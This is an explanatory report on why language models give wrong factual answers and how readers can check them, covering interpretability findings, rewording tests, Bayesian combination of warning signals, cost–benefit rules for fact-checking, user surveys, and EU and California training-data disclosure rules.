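In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it gives a wrong answer although the right one can be found in its activations. They used PopQA, a set of questions about people, books and similar subjects, and focused on the first token of each answer. A model's last step converts an activation vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Ruscio and Thompson applied this step to vectors from the middle layers to see which answers scored highest there. They counted the right answer as readable if it scored higher than answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. They also tried two trained methods of reading the activations and checked one against a control trained on random labels.

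Many of the failures were readable by all three methods, but the model still chose another token. The choice depends on the margin

M = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest competitor

In an invented example, the right city has a logit of 14.1 and another city has 14.9, so M is −0.8 and the model names the wrong city. Common tokens tend to start with an advantage, so a rare right answer needs more support from the question to overtake a common wrong one. However, removing that advantage rarely brought back the right answer, so it isn't the main problem.

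The main analysis covers eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In most of them, raising the support for the right token to a level typical of successful answers made the model choose that token in most of the cases where it had failed. Most of the complete answers were still wrong, because a model can start a name correctly and finish it incorrectly. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so a reader can't use it to correct a chatbot.

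Ruscio and Thompson also compared prompts that contained the same question but differed in formatting or in the line of instructions. For some facts, one format produced the right answer and another didn't. When the researchers copied late-layer activations from the successful run into the failing one, support for the right answer increased. This explains some effects of wording, because two prompts can both lead the model toward the right answer while only one gives that answer enough support for the model to output it.

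The experiments measure whether the right answer can be decoded. They don't show that the model represented its own uncertainty and answered anyway. For that, it would need an internal signal that separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Other researchers have found roughly this kind of signal for names.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A probe tests for something the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders can also find patterns that nobody has named. They address a problem called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units, so most units respond to several unrelated things.

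A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and penalises having many features active at once, so most f values are zero for any token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language". If they artificially increase the feature's value and the model starts to use more legal language, the label is probably good.

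Kelly's review of this work mentions that 512 units in a small model yielded more than 4,000 interpretable features, and that Claude 3 Sonnet yielded millions. But when researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on the same data, only about 30% of the features matched. A feature is therefore one useful way to describe a model's activations, and others may work equally well.

Attribution graphs show how features affect one another on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method has five steps:

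1. Train substitute components that imitate parts of the model but work with sparse features.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the later features and the score of the output token.
4. Remove the weak connections and group features that have similar meanings.
5. Increase or reduce those features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

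The fifth step matters because the substitutes only approximate the original calculation, so a graph might show a route that the original model doesn't use.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others. A group of features associated with "I can't answer" is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates another group, associated with known people and things, which suppresses the first. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, because the unfamiliar name leaves the "I can't answer" features active.

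When the researchers then activated the "known answer" group of features during the question about Batkin, the model gave the invented answer that he played chess.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. A prompt asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and to decline if it couldn't answer confidently. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked about a less familiar researcher, it declined. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers, so it produced a plausible title from the right field.

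*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active for names the model could answer questions about, and others for names it couldn't, across films, cities, songs and sports players. Increasing the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about familiar names, and increasing the "known" features made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. Since the researchers had found these features in the base model, before post-training, their effect on the chat model suggests that post-training taught the model to refuse partly by reusing a distinction it had already learned.

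A famous name in a question is therefore weak evidence that the model can recall the specific fact requested. The finding may also help explain why GPT-5.4 made a slightly larger share of errors about popular entities than about obscure ones. This is a guess, because nobody has traced those errors through GPT-5.4's features, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Gemma 2 models are all from 2024.

These explanations also come from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covers only part of the calculation behind one answer. The known-name mechanism is well supported where researchers have tested it, but invented paper titles may not all have the same cause.

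### Kelly's account of stable regions

*Compression, Dynamics, and Control* goes further than these findings. Kelly proposes that the representational space may contain stable regions, which correspond to ways of behaving such as apologising or refusing, and that leaving such a region may be harder than entering it. To test this, Kelly defines an asymmetry coefficient:

A = R_out / R_in

R_in is the smallest push, applied to the activations along a chosen direction, that moves the model into a way of behaving, and R_out is the smallest push that moves it out again. If it takes a push of length 2 to make a model apologetic and one of length 6 to stop it, A is 3. Kelly uses the coefficient to compare four explanations for why a model keeps behaving in the same way:

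| Explanation | Expected A | How the behaviour ends |
|---|---|---|
| The text so far makes more of the same probable | About 1 | Gradually |
| Post-training rewarded entering some behaviours more than leaving them | Above 1, but only for those behaviours | Gradually |
| Each new sentence reinforces the behaviour | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The model is in a stable region with a barrier around it | Above 1 for all kinds of behaviour | Suddenly, once the push is large enough |

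Kelly has not run this test and calls the account "a theoretical proposal rather than an established result" in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*.

Kelly expects that how a model reached a stable region could affect how hard it is to move, even if the context is the same, and considers this the most decisive part of the test. But a user who only types questions can't test this, because the text determines the activations in an ordinary language model. Two conversations with exactly the same tokens have the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so the model can't be harder to move in one of them because of its history. If the texts differ, that difference could explain the result. Researchers could create a real difference in history by altering the stored activations of one conversation.

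A reader can check an answer to an important question by asking it again in a new conversation, where the earlier text can't influence the reply. All four explanations support this check, so she doesn't need to settle the debate first.

### Asking one question in ten wordings

A checker can apply these findings in a perturbation test, changing the query in small ways and recording how the answer changes. Suppose she wants to know where a minor poet was born and a chatbot has answered "Siena". She writes ten versions of the question and asks each one in a new conversation, with web search off. Some versions change only the vocabulary or the word order. Others remove a presupposition or identify the poet by a book he wrote instead of by name. She leaves out "Which poet was born in Siena?" because it has more than one right answer.

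She then groups the answers by meaning. If seven say Siena, two say Pisa and one declines, agreement is 7/10, or 0.7. This doesn't mean that Siena has a 70% chance of being right. To find out how often answers with that level of agreement are right, she needs questions whose answers she already knows and that are as similar as possible to her own.

She could begin with one other poet from the same period who is about as obscure, and put his name into the same ten versions. If the model gives the same wrong city all ten times, she has learned that high agreement can be misleading for this kind of question. One poet isn't enough to estimate a rate, however. With 40 of them, she might get these results (the numbers are invented):

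| Answers that agree | Questions | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 6 to 8 | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| 5 or fewer | 10 | 2 (20%) |

Siena falls in the middle row, so its chance of being right is about 57%. That estimate comes from only 14 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The comparison is still more informative than the raw 0.7, and based on it she should look the answer up before using it.

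The matched questions also show which versions are hard in themselves. If the version that describes a poet by his book gets a wrong answer for most of the 40, even when the other versions get right ones, then a wrong answer to that version is weak evidence about Siena.

### Why agreement is not truth

All ten answers can be the same and still be wrong. If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, rewording the question won't help. Rewording also won't help if every version contains the cause of the error. For example, if Karpathy's name suppresses the refusal, ten questions that include his name may all produce an invented paper. This is a good reason to replace the name with a description in some versions, although the description may be just as familiar to the model.

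Agreement can also hide the fact that a question has no single answer. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. If a model takes it to mean physical harm in all ten versions of a question, it could give the same answer every time, even though informed people disagree. The checker should therefore also ask the model what the question could mean, or list the possible meanings herself.

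### Why disagreement is not always error

Queries that look like paraphrases sometimes ask different questions. "When was the university founded?" and "When did the university open?" can have different answers, because a university may have received its charter in 1871 and admitted its first students in 1874. If the ten versions produce both years, the model may have answered every one correctly. The checker can look for this by grouping the answers by wording. If "founded" always gives 1871 and "open" always gives 1874, the disagreement probably comes from the question. If both years turn up at random under both wordings, the model's recall is a more likely cause.

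Answers can also differ in detail. "Siena" and "Tuscany" can both be right, since Siena is in Tuscany. Calderon and colleagues used a separate label for answers that were correct at a different level of detail, and left them out when calculating accuracy. A checker who counted such answers as disagreements would underestimate how consistent the model is.

Vague terms are harder to deal with. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, such as "tall", which have one meaning with unclear limits. If a model calls the poet "influential" in five of ten answers, there may be no fact to recall. The checker would have to replace the word with something she can count, such as how many later poets cited him.

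The full test takes 410 queries, ten for the original question and ten for each of the 40 matched ones, although the checker can reuse the matched results for other poets. None of the studies by Calderon, Gekhman, or Ruscio and their colleagues tests whether asking a question in ten wordings reveals more errors than asking it ten times in one wording. She can test this for her own subject by also asking each matched question ten times in a single wording, then checking whether agreement across wordings or agreement across repeats better separates right answers from wrong ones.

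## Combining the checks into one procedure

Putting 410 queries to a chatbot for each claim in a forty-claim answer would take far too long, and most of the claims wouldn't be worth the effort. A reader has to decide which checks to run on which claims, and what to conclude when the results conflict. A brief search found no published procedure that combines corpus frequency, subject coverage and query wording with an accuracy check, and so no test of one, though several partial versions exist.

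The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports growing interest in methods that combine a model's confidence, the agreement among its answers and outside evidence. These methods leave out the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues combined corpus counts with a model's own probabilities, but they didn't reword the questions or measure coverage.

### A system that searches by subject

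*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system to a combined procedure. A language model first answers from its parameters, then rates its confidence in each claim. If the rating reaches a threshold, for example 70, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, a "domain detector" classifies the question by subject and picks archives to search, such as medical or legal databases, with the open web as a fallback. The model discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest, and checks each claim in it against those documents. If too few claims have support after both searches, the user gets an apology instead of an answer.

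Haque and colleagues tried this on 650 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A second model compared each of the system's answers with the one Llama gave without searching. It chose the system's answer in 365 of 586 valid comparisons (62%) and the answer without searching in 65, and rated the rest as ties. The other 64 questions produced no result because the search quota ran out. The system's win rate ranged from 50% on general knowledge to 84% on questions about who held a role in a given period.

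A win here means only that the judge preferred an answer, not that the answer was correct. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of choosing an archive from the effect of searching, so any system with web search might have done about as well. On four of the five question sets, between 14% and 33% of the claims in the final answers still had no support in the retrieved documents. Haque and colleagues attribute the highest figure to mismatched units and years. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the system doesn't search. The system uses the subject of a question to choose where to search, but not to estimate how uncertain the answer is.

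About 14 of the 65 losses involved false premises. When a question assumed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed a second title, although that win was his first. Haque and colleagues recommend checking whether a question has an answer before searching for one.

### Kelly's earlier method and a framework for users

The year before proposing the new checks, Kelly described twenty "lenses" in *The Epistemic Suite* (2025). Each lens is a set of instructions for finding one kind of problem in a model's output. The user pastes the instructions into a chat and has the model apply them to a passage. One lens is for finding uncertain claims stated as certain. If a chatbot writes that a patient *will* have a particular outcome, applying the lens should produce a note suggesting "may" or a base rate. Users apply more lenses when more is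 at stake, stop once two rounds in a row haven't changed their interpretation, and record why they stopped.

Kelly wants users to consider the prompt, the training data and the model's settings before they ask whether a claim is true, which anticipates the 2026 proposal. But pasted instructions don't give a model access to its training corpus, so it generates anything it writes about the corpus without inspecting it. Kelly partly allows for this by telling users not to treat a model's claim that it ran a lens as evidence that it did.

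Kelly also judges the Suite by whether it exposes hidden problems and slows hasty conclusions, and rejects accuracy as the measure of success. A lens could meet that standard even if it flagged true claims as often as false ones. Kelly's evaluation includes no error rates or comparison with other ways of checking, so we can't tell whether the lenses help anyone find mistakes.

In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from what users want and list ten problems in getting knowledge from a chatbot, such as when it should decline to answer, how much it should hedge, and whether its citations are reliable. Of the 128 custom instructions they collected from Reddit, 92% addressed at least one of these problems. In the policies and product documents they reviewed, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered a way to confirm that a model had followed such an instruction.

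The framework describes a user's preferences and doesn't detect errors. Its most useful part for a checker is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how the user weighs avoiding error against avoiding ignorance. A user near 0 would rather miss a truth than accept a falsehood, while a user near 1 wants as many answers as possible, even if some are false.

### A constructed procedure

The following procedure is a construction. Researchers have studied most of its steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole.

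1. Split the answer into claims that could be true or false independently. Add anything the question assumed, since a false premise can affect every claim.
2. Estimate what it would cost to rely on each claim if it were wrong.
3. Estimate the chance of error from the model's record on similar questions, with common and rare subjects counted separately.
4. Ask about the claim in several wordings, each in a new conversation, and note how often the answers agree.
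5. Look for support in a source that doesn't depend on the model. If the answer cites a source, open it.
6. Accept the claim, correct it, escalate it to someone who knows the subject, or withhold it.
7. Record the model, the date, the wordings, the sources and the decision.

The order is flexible. If a good source takes only a minute to open, a reader should go straight to it, because the error estimate and the rewording mainly help her decide whether to check a source.

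The record lets someone else repeat the check, and every claim that a source confirms or refutes becomes a test question with a known answer. As these questions accumulate, the reader can better estimate how often the model is wrong about her own subject. She also needs to look up a few claims at random, because a record of only the claims she already suspected would overstate the model's error rate.

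Software can score the agreement between long answers. *HalluScan* (2026) splits each of five responses to the same question into claims. For every pair, it divides the number of shared claims by the total number of distinct claims. Suppose one response describes a poet as a notary born in Siena in 1270, and another gives the same place and year but describes him as a judge. They share two of four distinct claims, so their agreement is 0.5. The final score is 1 minus the average agreement over all ten pairs, so a high score suggests hallucination.

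A response that leaves out the poet's job also lowers the agreement, and a single score for a paragraph doesn't show which claim keeps changing. A reader deciding about one claim should count the answers for that claim.

### A common claim and an obscure one

Suppose a curator is writing an exhibition wall panel. A chatbot without web search has told her that Dante was born in Florence and that a minor poet of the same period was born in Siena. She has tested the chatbot on 1,000 similar claims about Italian writers, and 100 of them were wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If she knew nothing else about the two claims, she should give each a 10% chance of being wrong.

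In her test, 40 of the 100 wrong claims were about obscure writers, compared with 90 of the 900 right ones. Obscurity is therefore four times as common among wrong claims (40%) as among right ones (10%). The minor poet is obscure, so the claim about his birthplace has a 40/130, or 31%, chance of being wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same result:

odds of error after a signal = odds before × (share of wrong claims with the signal / share of right claims with it)

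The odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 makes them 4 to 9, which is a chance of 4/13, or 31%.

The curator now asks for the poet's birthplace in ten wordings, and the answers vary a lot. In her test, answers varied this much for 60% of the wrong claims and 20% of the right ones, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds of error by 3 gives 12 to 9, which raises the chance of error to 57%.

That second multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent in a particular sense. Among right claims, varying answers have to be as common for obscure writers as for familiar ones, and the same has to hold among wrong claims. Her test results show that this isn't so:

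| Writer and answers | Wrong claims | Right claims | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, answers vary | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| Obscure, answers steady | 16 | 54 | 23% |
| Familiar, answers vary | 36 | 144 | 20% |
| Familiar, answers steady | 24 | 666 | 3.5% |

The model's answers varied for 40% of the correct claims about obscure writers (36 of 90), but only 18% of the correct claims about familiar ones (144 of 810). Varying answers are therefore weaker evidence of an error when the writer is obscure. The Siena claim has a 40% chance of being wrong, well below 57%. The Florence claim, which is about a familiar writer and got steady answers, has a 3.5% chance of being wrong.

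### Signals with a common cause

Real signals are probably dependent in this way too. If a corpus contains only a few documents about a minor poet, the model will tend to do badly on test questions about similar poets, and its probability will be spread over several cities, so its answers will vary. Rarity, low coverage and unstable answers may then all reflect the same shortage of text, in which case a checker who multiplies three ratios counts that shortage three times. When several lenses raise the same issue, one of Kelly's lenses includes the sensible advice to "treat this as one problem, not many".

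Counting combinations of signals, as in the curator's table, doesn't require assuming that the signals are independent, but each added signal divides the test claims into smaller groups. With many signals, she would do better to fit a statistical model that estimates how much each signal adds once the others are known, then test it on claims she didn't use to fit it.

The ratio for unsteady answers also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that persist when the prompt changes from errors that come and go. Most errors persisted on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, while many more seemed random on Med-HALT, a medical test. Rewording the question would therefore catch a fair number of the medical errors but few of the misconceptions, so a steady answer is less reassuring on a subject with a well-known myth.

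A different model can give a somewhat more independent check. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), several models answer the same question, so the others can outvote one that is consistently wrong. The hypothesis is that models with different training data and architectures are less likely to share gaps or make the same guesses, though Kim and colleagues found that they still share some.

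A library record or reference book is usually a better check than another model's answer, because its contents don't depend on any model's training. But it must rest on independent evidence, since a copy of the page the model learned from adds almost nothing.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

p × d × L > C

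Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose reprinting the panel would cost £400, a lookup reveals 90% of errors, and the curator's time costs £30 an hour.

| Claim | Chance of error | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minor poet was born in Siena | 40% | £144 | £90 (three hours in a library) |
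| Dante was born in Florence | 3.5% | £12.60 | £0.50 (one minute online) |

Both lookups are worth making, but the one for Dante saves far more per pound spent. If the curator has little time and starts with the riskiest claim, she could spend a whole morning on the minor poet and never get to the easy lookups.

But the 3.5% is an average over everyone she classed as familiar. If the model is wrong about writers as famous as Dante only once in 1,000 claims, looking him up saves an expected 36 pence, which isn't quite worth the minute it takes. The choice of reference class can therefore change whether a check is worthwhile.

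Signals also take money and time to collect. *Decoding Memories* (2025) notes that generating several responses adds to the computing cost of detection, and a person also has to write the wordings and read the answers. Rewording is useful only if the result could change what she does. The £90 library visit is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 25%. An obscure claim starts at 31%, so without rewording she would go. Steady answers across wordings would lower the chance to 23%, and she would not go. Across the obscure claims in her test, knowing whether the answers are steady before she decides saves an average of about £4 per claim, enough to pay for eight minutes of rewording.

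If an error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, L is so large that the rule favours checking almost any checkable claim. The signals then matter mostly for claims with no accessible source.

After the library visit, the curator accepts the claim if a reliable biography cites a contemporary record for Siena. If the record gives Pisa, she corrects the claim. If two good reference works give different birthplaces, she asks a specialist, and if she finds nothing, she leaves the birthplace off the panel. The claim may well be true, though, and visitors would then miss a fact they could have learned. A user who cares more about coverage than about avoiding errors might print "probably Siena" instead.

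### How people check now

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, between December 2024 and January 2025. Five had never used a language model. Of the others, 38% said they always verify ChatGPT's answers, 51% selectively and 11% never.

A quarter of the participants said they checked more when an error would have worse consequences. One came close to the cost rule and was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge it, and when it seemed illogical. Others checked only answers that seemed wrong or strange. That works for an answer that contradicts common sense, but "Siena" wouldn't seem strange as the birthplace of an Italian poet, even if it were wrong.

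Participants reported their own behaviour, and some contradicted themselves, saying that they always verify answers but also that they rely on summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues also cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on model outputs without checking their accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content. The three surveys had different participants and questions, so their figures can't be averaged. The 38% still looks like a high estimate of how many people always check.

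### Whether visible sources improve judgement

One in five participants in the same survey wanted chatbots to cite sources consistently. Sources could help people judge answers or just make the answers look more trustworthy. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised users' trust even when the citations were random. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which trust fell once people checked the references and found them inaccurate. A citation may therefore mislead readers unless they open it.

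Researchers can't tell from trust alone whether people's judgement has improved. In a hypothetical example, people accept 70% of true answers and 40% of false ones without citations, and 90% and 60% with them. Trust rises by 20 percentage points, but the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false answers stays at 30 points, so people are no better at telling them apart. Researchers have to include answers they know to be false and measure whether that gap widens.

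Warning signals carry the same risk. If software marks a claim as "familiar subject, steady answers", a reader may trust a popular misconception more than she would without the label.

### A trial of the added signals

A trial could compare how many errors people find per hour with and without the signals. It would use answers from a current chatbot with web search turned off, covering several subjects and both common and obscure claims. Specialists would have to decide beforehand which claims are wrong. They should do this over several rounds, with the evidence for each side in front of them, because the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues were much less accurate when they worked unaided.

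Each checker would work for an hour in each of four conditions, in random order and with different answers each time:

- No ranking: the checker has a search engine and library databases, and chooses which claims to check.
- Repeat ranking: the checker has the same tools, and software ranks the claims by how much the chatbot's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly.
- Full ranking: the software also uses subject, rarity and rewording, and takes into account how long each claim should take to check.
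- Random ranking: the display looks the same as in the full ranking, but the order is random.

The repeat ranking should account for checking time in the same way as the full ranking. Otherwise the full ranking could perform better just by putting quick lookups first. The researchers would also have to fit both rankings on claims outside the trial.

The main result would be

errors correctly identified / hours of human work

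The hours have to include the time people spend preparing the signals, such as writing matched questions. Those questions can serve many claims, so the researchers should decide before the trial how many claims will share that time. They also need separate counts of computing costs, true claims that checkers wrongly reject, and errors that checkers skip because the ranking put them near the bottom. Misplaced trust would show up in those skipped errors.

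Suppose checkers find 6 errors an hour with no ranking and 7.5 with the full ranking. If the counts vary only by chance, the trial needs about 47 hours of checking in each of these two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some answers contain more errors than others, so the trial would need more hours than this.

If the full ranking does better than no ranking but no better than the repeat ranking, then subject, rarity and rewording aren't worth the extra work. If the random ranking does as well as the full one, people may be finding more errors only because any list makes them work more systematically.

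Counting errors corrected per hour also favours those that are quick to find. A checker who corrects ten birth years would score higher than one who spends the hour correcting one dangerous drug dose. Before the trial starts, the specialists should therefore estimate the harm each error could cause, so that the researchers can also report how much expected harm the checkers prevented per hour.

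## The access, disclosure and institutions the checks require

The curator who tested a chatbot on Italian writers needed only its answers, some reference books and her own time. To find out how often the minor poet occurs in the training corpus, she would need something that the developer has and usually keeps private. The checks a person can run depend on how much of the model she can see:

| What the checker can see | Checks this permits |
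|---|---|
| Outputs only | Looking claims up, rewording the question, measuring error rates on test questions |
| Outputs with token probabilities | The same, plus scoring the model's confidence, dating its knowledge by perplexity, and testing whether it trained on a given text |
| A searchable index of the corpus | Counting facts and phrases, finding matching text |
| Weights, activations and training records | Probes, attribution graphs, influence estimates, retraining without a document |

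The curator needed only the AI's outputs for nearly everything she did. Corpus counts would help her separate common subjects from rare ones, but she can do that roughly by checking how many reference works mention a writer.

A checker can have one kind of access without the kinds above it in the table. For example, anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models and read their activations, but outsiders can't search the models' training text.

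### What current models offer

Olmo 3 comes closest to offering all of this, because its developers publish the weights and the training text. Users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 get outputs and a general description of the training data. Some commercial services also return token probabilities, depending on the company and model.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored large developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition, according to an outside site's summary, aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average fell partly because the Stanford team made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which came last. Stanford CRFM's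 *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed, which are now a generation or more old.

A good transparency score wouldn't help someone who wants to count facts in the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for disclosing how it acquires data, based on a passage that lists public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data generated at Anthropic. A reader learns the kinds of source but not how much text came from any of them.

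### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, open or closed, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

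Providers have to follow an official form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. It covers every stage of training, but its mandatory parts leave out documents that a system retrieves while answering. Suppose the curator wants to know how much text about medieval Italian poetry a model trained on. The form has three entries that might help:

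- **Amount of text.** The provider ticks one of three ranges. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit.
- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links to each "large" one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data it used of that type. If it used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. A specialist archive with a billion tokens on Italian literature would be far below the threshold.
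- **Websites.** The provider lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Even a complete form wouldn't answer her question. The domain list could show that the model trained on a particular large website, but not how much of the text concerned poetry. The Commission states that the form doesn't require the exact mix of sources.

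The forms for leading models contain less than this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the text range as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same text range and mentions reference sites, document-sharing sites and math sites. It also says the sites include .com, .org and .net addresses, but these endings are too common to narrow down the sites much.

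The dates are more useful. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection for GPT-6 Astra, which went on the EU market on 3 September. The collection date limits what the model's original parameters could contain, but this limit is only four weeks earlier than the one the release date already sets.

The form works best when a model was trained mostly on public datasets, because a checker can follow the links, download the data and count for herself. She would still have to guess how the data was filtered, because providers only need to describe the filtering in general terms.

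### How good the published summaries are

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four documents labelled as public summaries of training content, plus a similar one for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each and weighting the important ones more heavily. One person scored the documents and another checked the scores.

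Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued the assessments. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models, gpt-oss among them, that seem to need a summary but have none that the lab could find. Some of its grades are:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
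| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

"Usefulness" here means how well a summary helps people such as authors and photographers enforce their rights, so it's a poor guide to whether the summary helps anyone check a fact. The image company Bria trains only on licensed data, and the form requires little information about such data. Bria's summary gets an A+ for usefulness even though it gives almost no information about how often any subject occurs.

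The original scores also seem inconsistent. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, and its overall score is 86%. An error of that size couldn't close the gap between Apertus and Phi-4, but it could move a model by a grade or more.

The AI Accountability Lab's specific complaints are more informative than its grades. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries when enforcement began, and that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes a new version with each crawl, so without the version nobody can reconstruct which pages a model might have trained on.

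### California's AB 2013

California's law has a purpose closer to the curator's. Its sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge whether they have confidence in an AI system, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to Tech Policy Press, the summary covers, among other things, who owns the datasets and how the developer acquired them. The statute also requires the number of data points, which developers can give as a general range.

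Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's first disclosure as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. Both are general and don't detail particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

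So the curator could not use either law to find out how often the poet's birthplace occurs in a corpus, or how much of the corpus is about medieval poetry. Stricter enforcement might get her a list of websites, but she would need a different law to get counts by subject.

### Counting in an open corpus instead

She could count mentions of the poet in a public corpus and assume that the closed corpus is similar. This is a reasonable start, because Kandpal and colleagues found closely matching counts across five separately collected corpora, and OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source.

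But those five corpora date from 2022 or earlier, and developers now add a lot of text that isn't on the public web. Anthropic's summary mentions physical texts that the company acquired, and a poet with no web page may well appear in a printed anthology. OpenAI says it uses models to generate training examples in subjects and languages where specialised data is scarce. So a subject that is rare online could be less rare in the training data. Text written by a model may repeat that model's mistakes, though, and no public corpus would contain them.

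So a high public count is fairly good evidence that a subject was common in training, unless the developer filtered it out. A low count is weaker evidence that the subject was rare in training, which is unfortunate because a checker would use low counts as warnings.

### Testing whether a model trained on a text

A membership test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Min-K% Prob, a well-known method that Shi and colleagues published in 2023, examines the tokens in a passage to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. A model trained on the passage should assign very low probabilities to few of the tokens.

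One test of whether a model trained on a passage averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the passage's least probable tokens. In an invented example, the test uses the two least probable tokens in a passage of ten. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the average is −4.26. If it gives them 0.10 and 0.20, the average is −1.96, which counts as a sign that the model trained on the passage. However, a passage full of stock phrases gets a high average even if the model never trained on it.

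In 2024 Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on models whose training corpus is public, so they knew the right answers. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing old texts in the corpus with newer texts outside it, so the tests may have been detecting the age of the writing.

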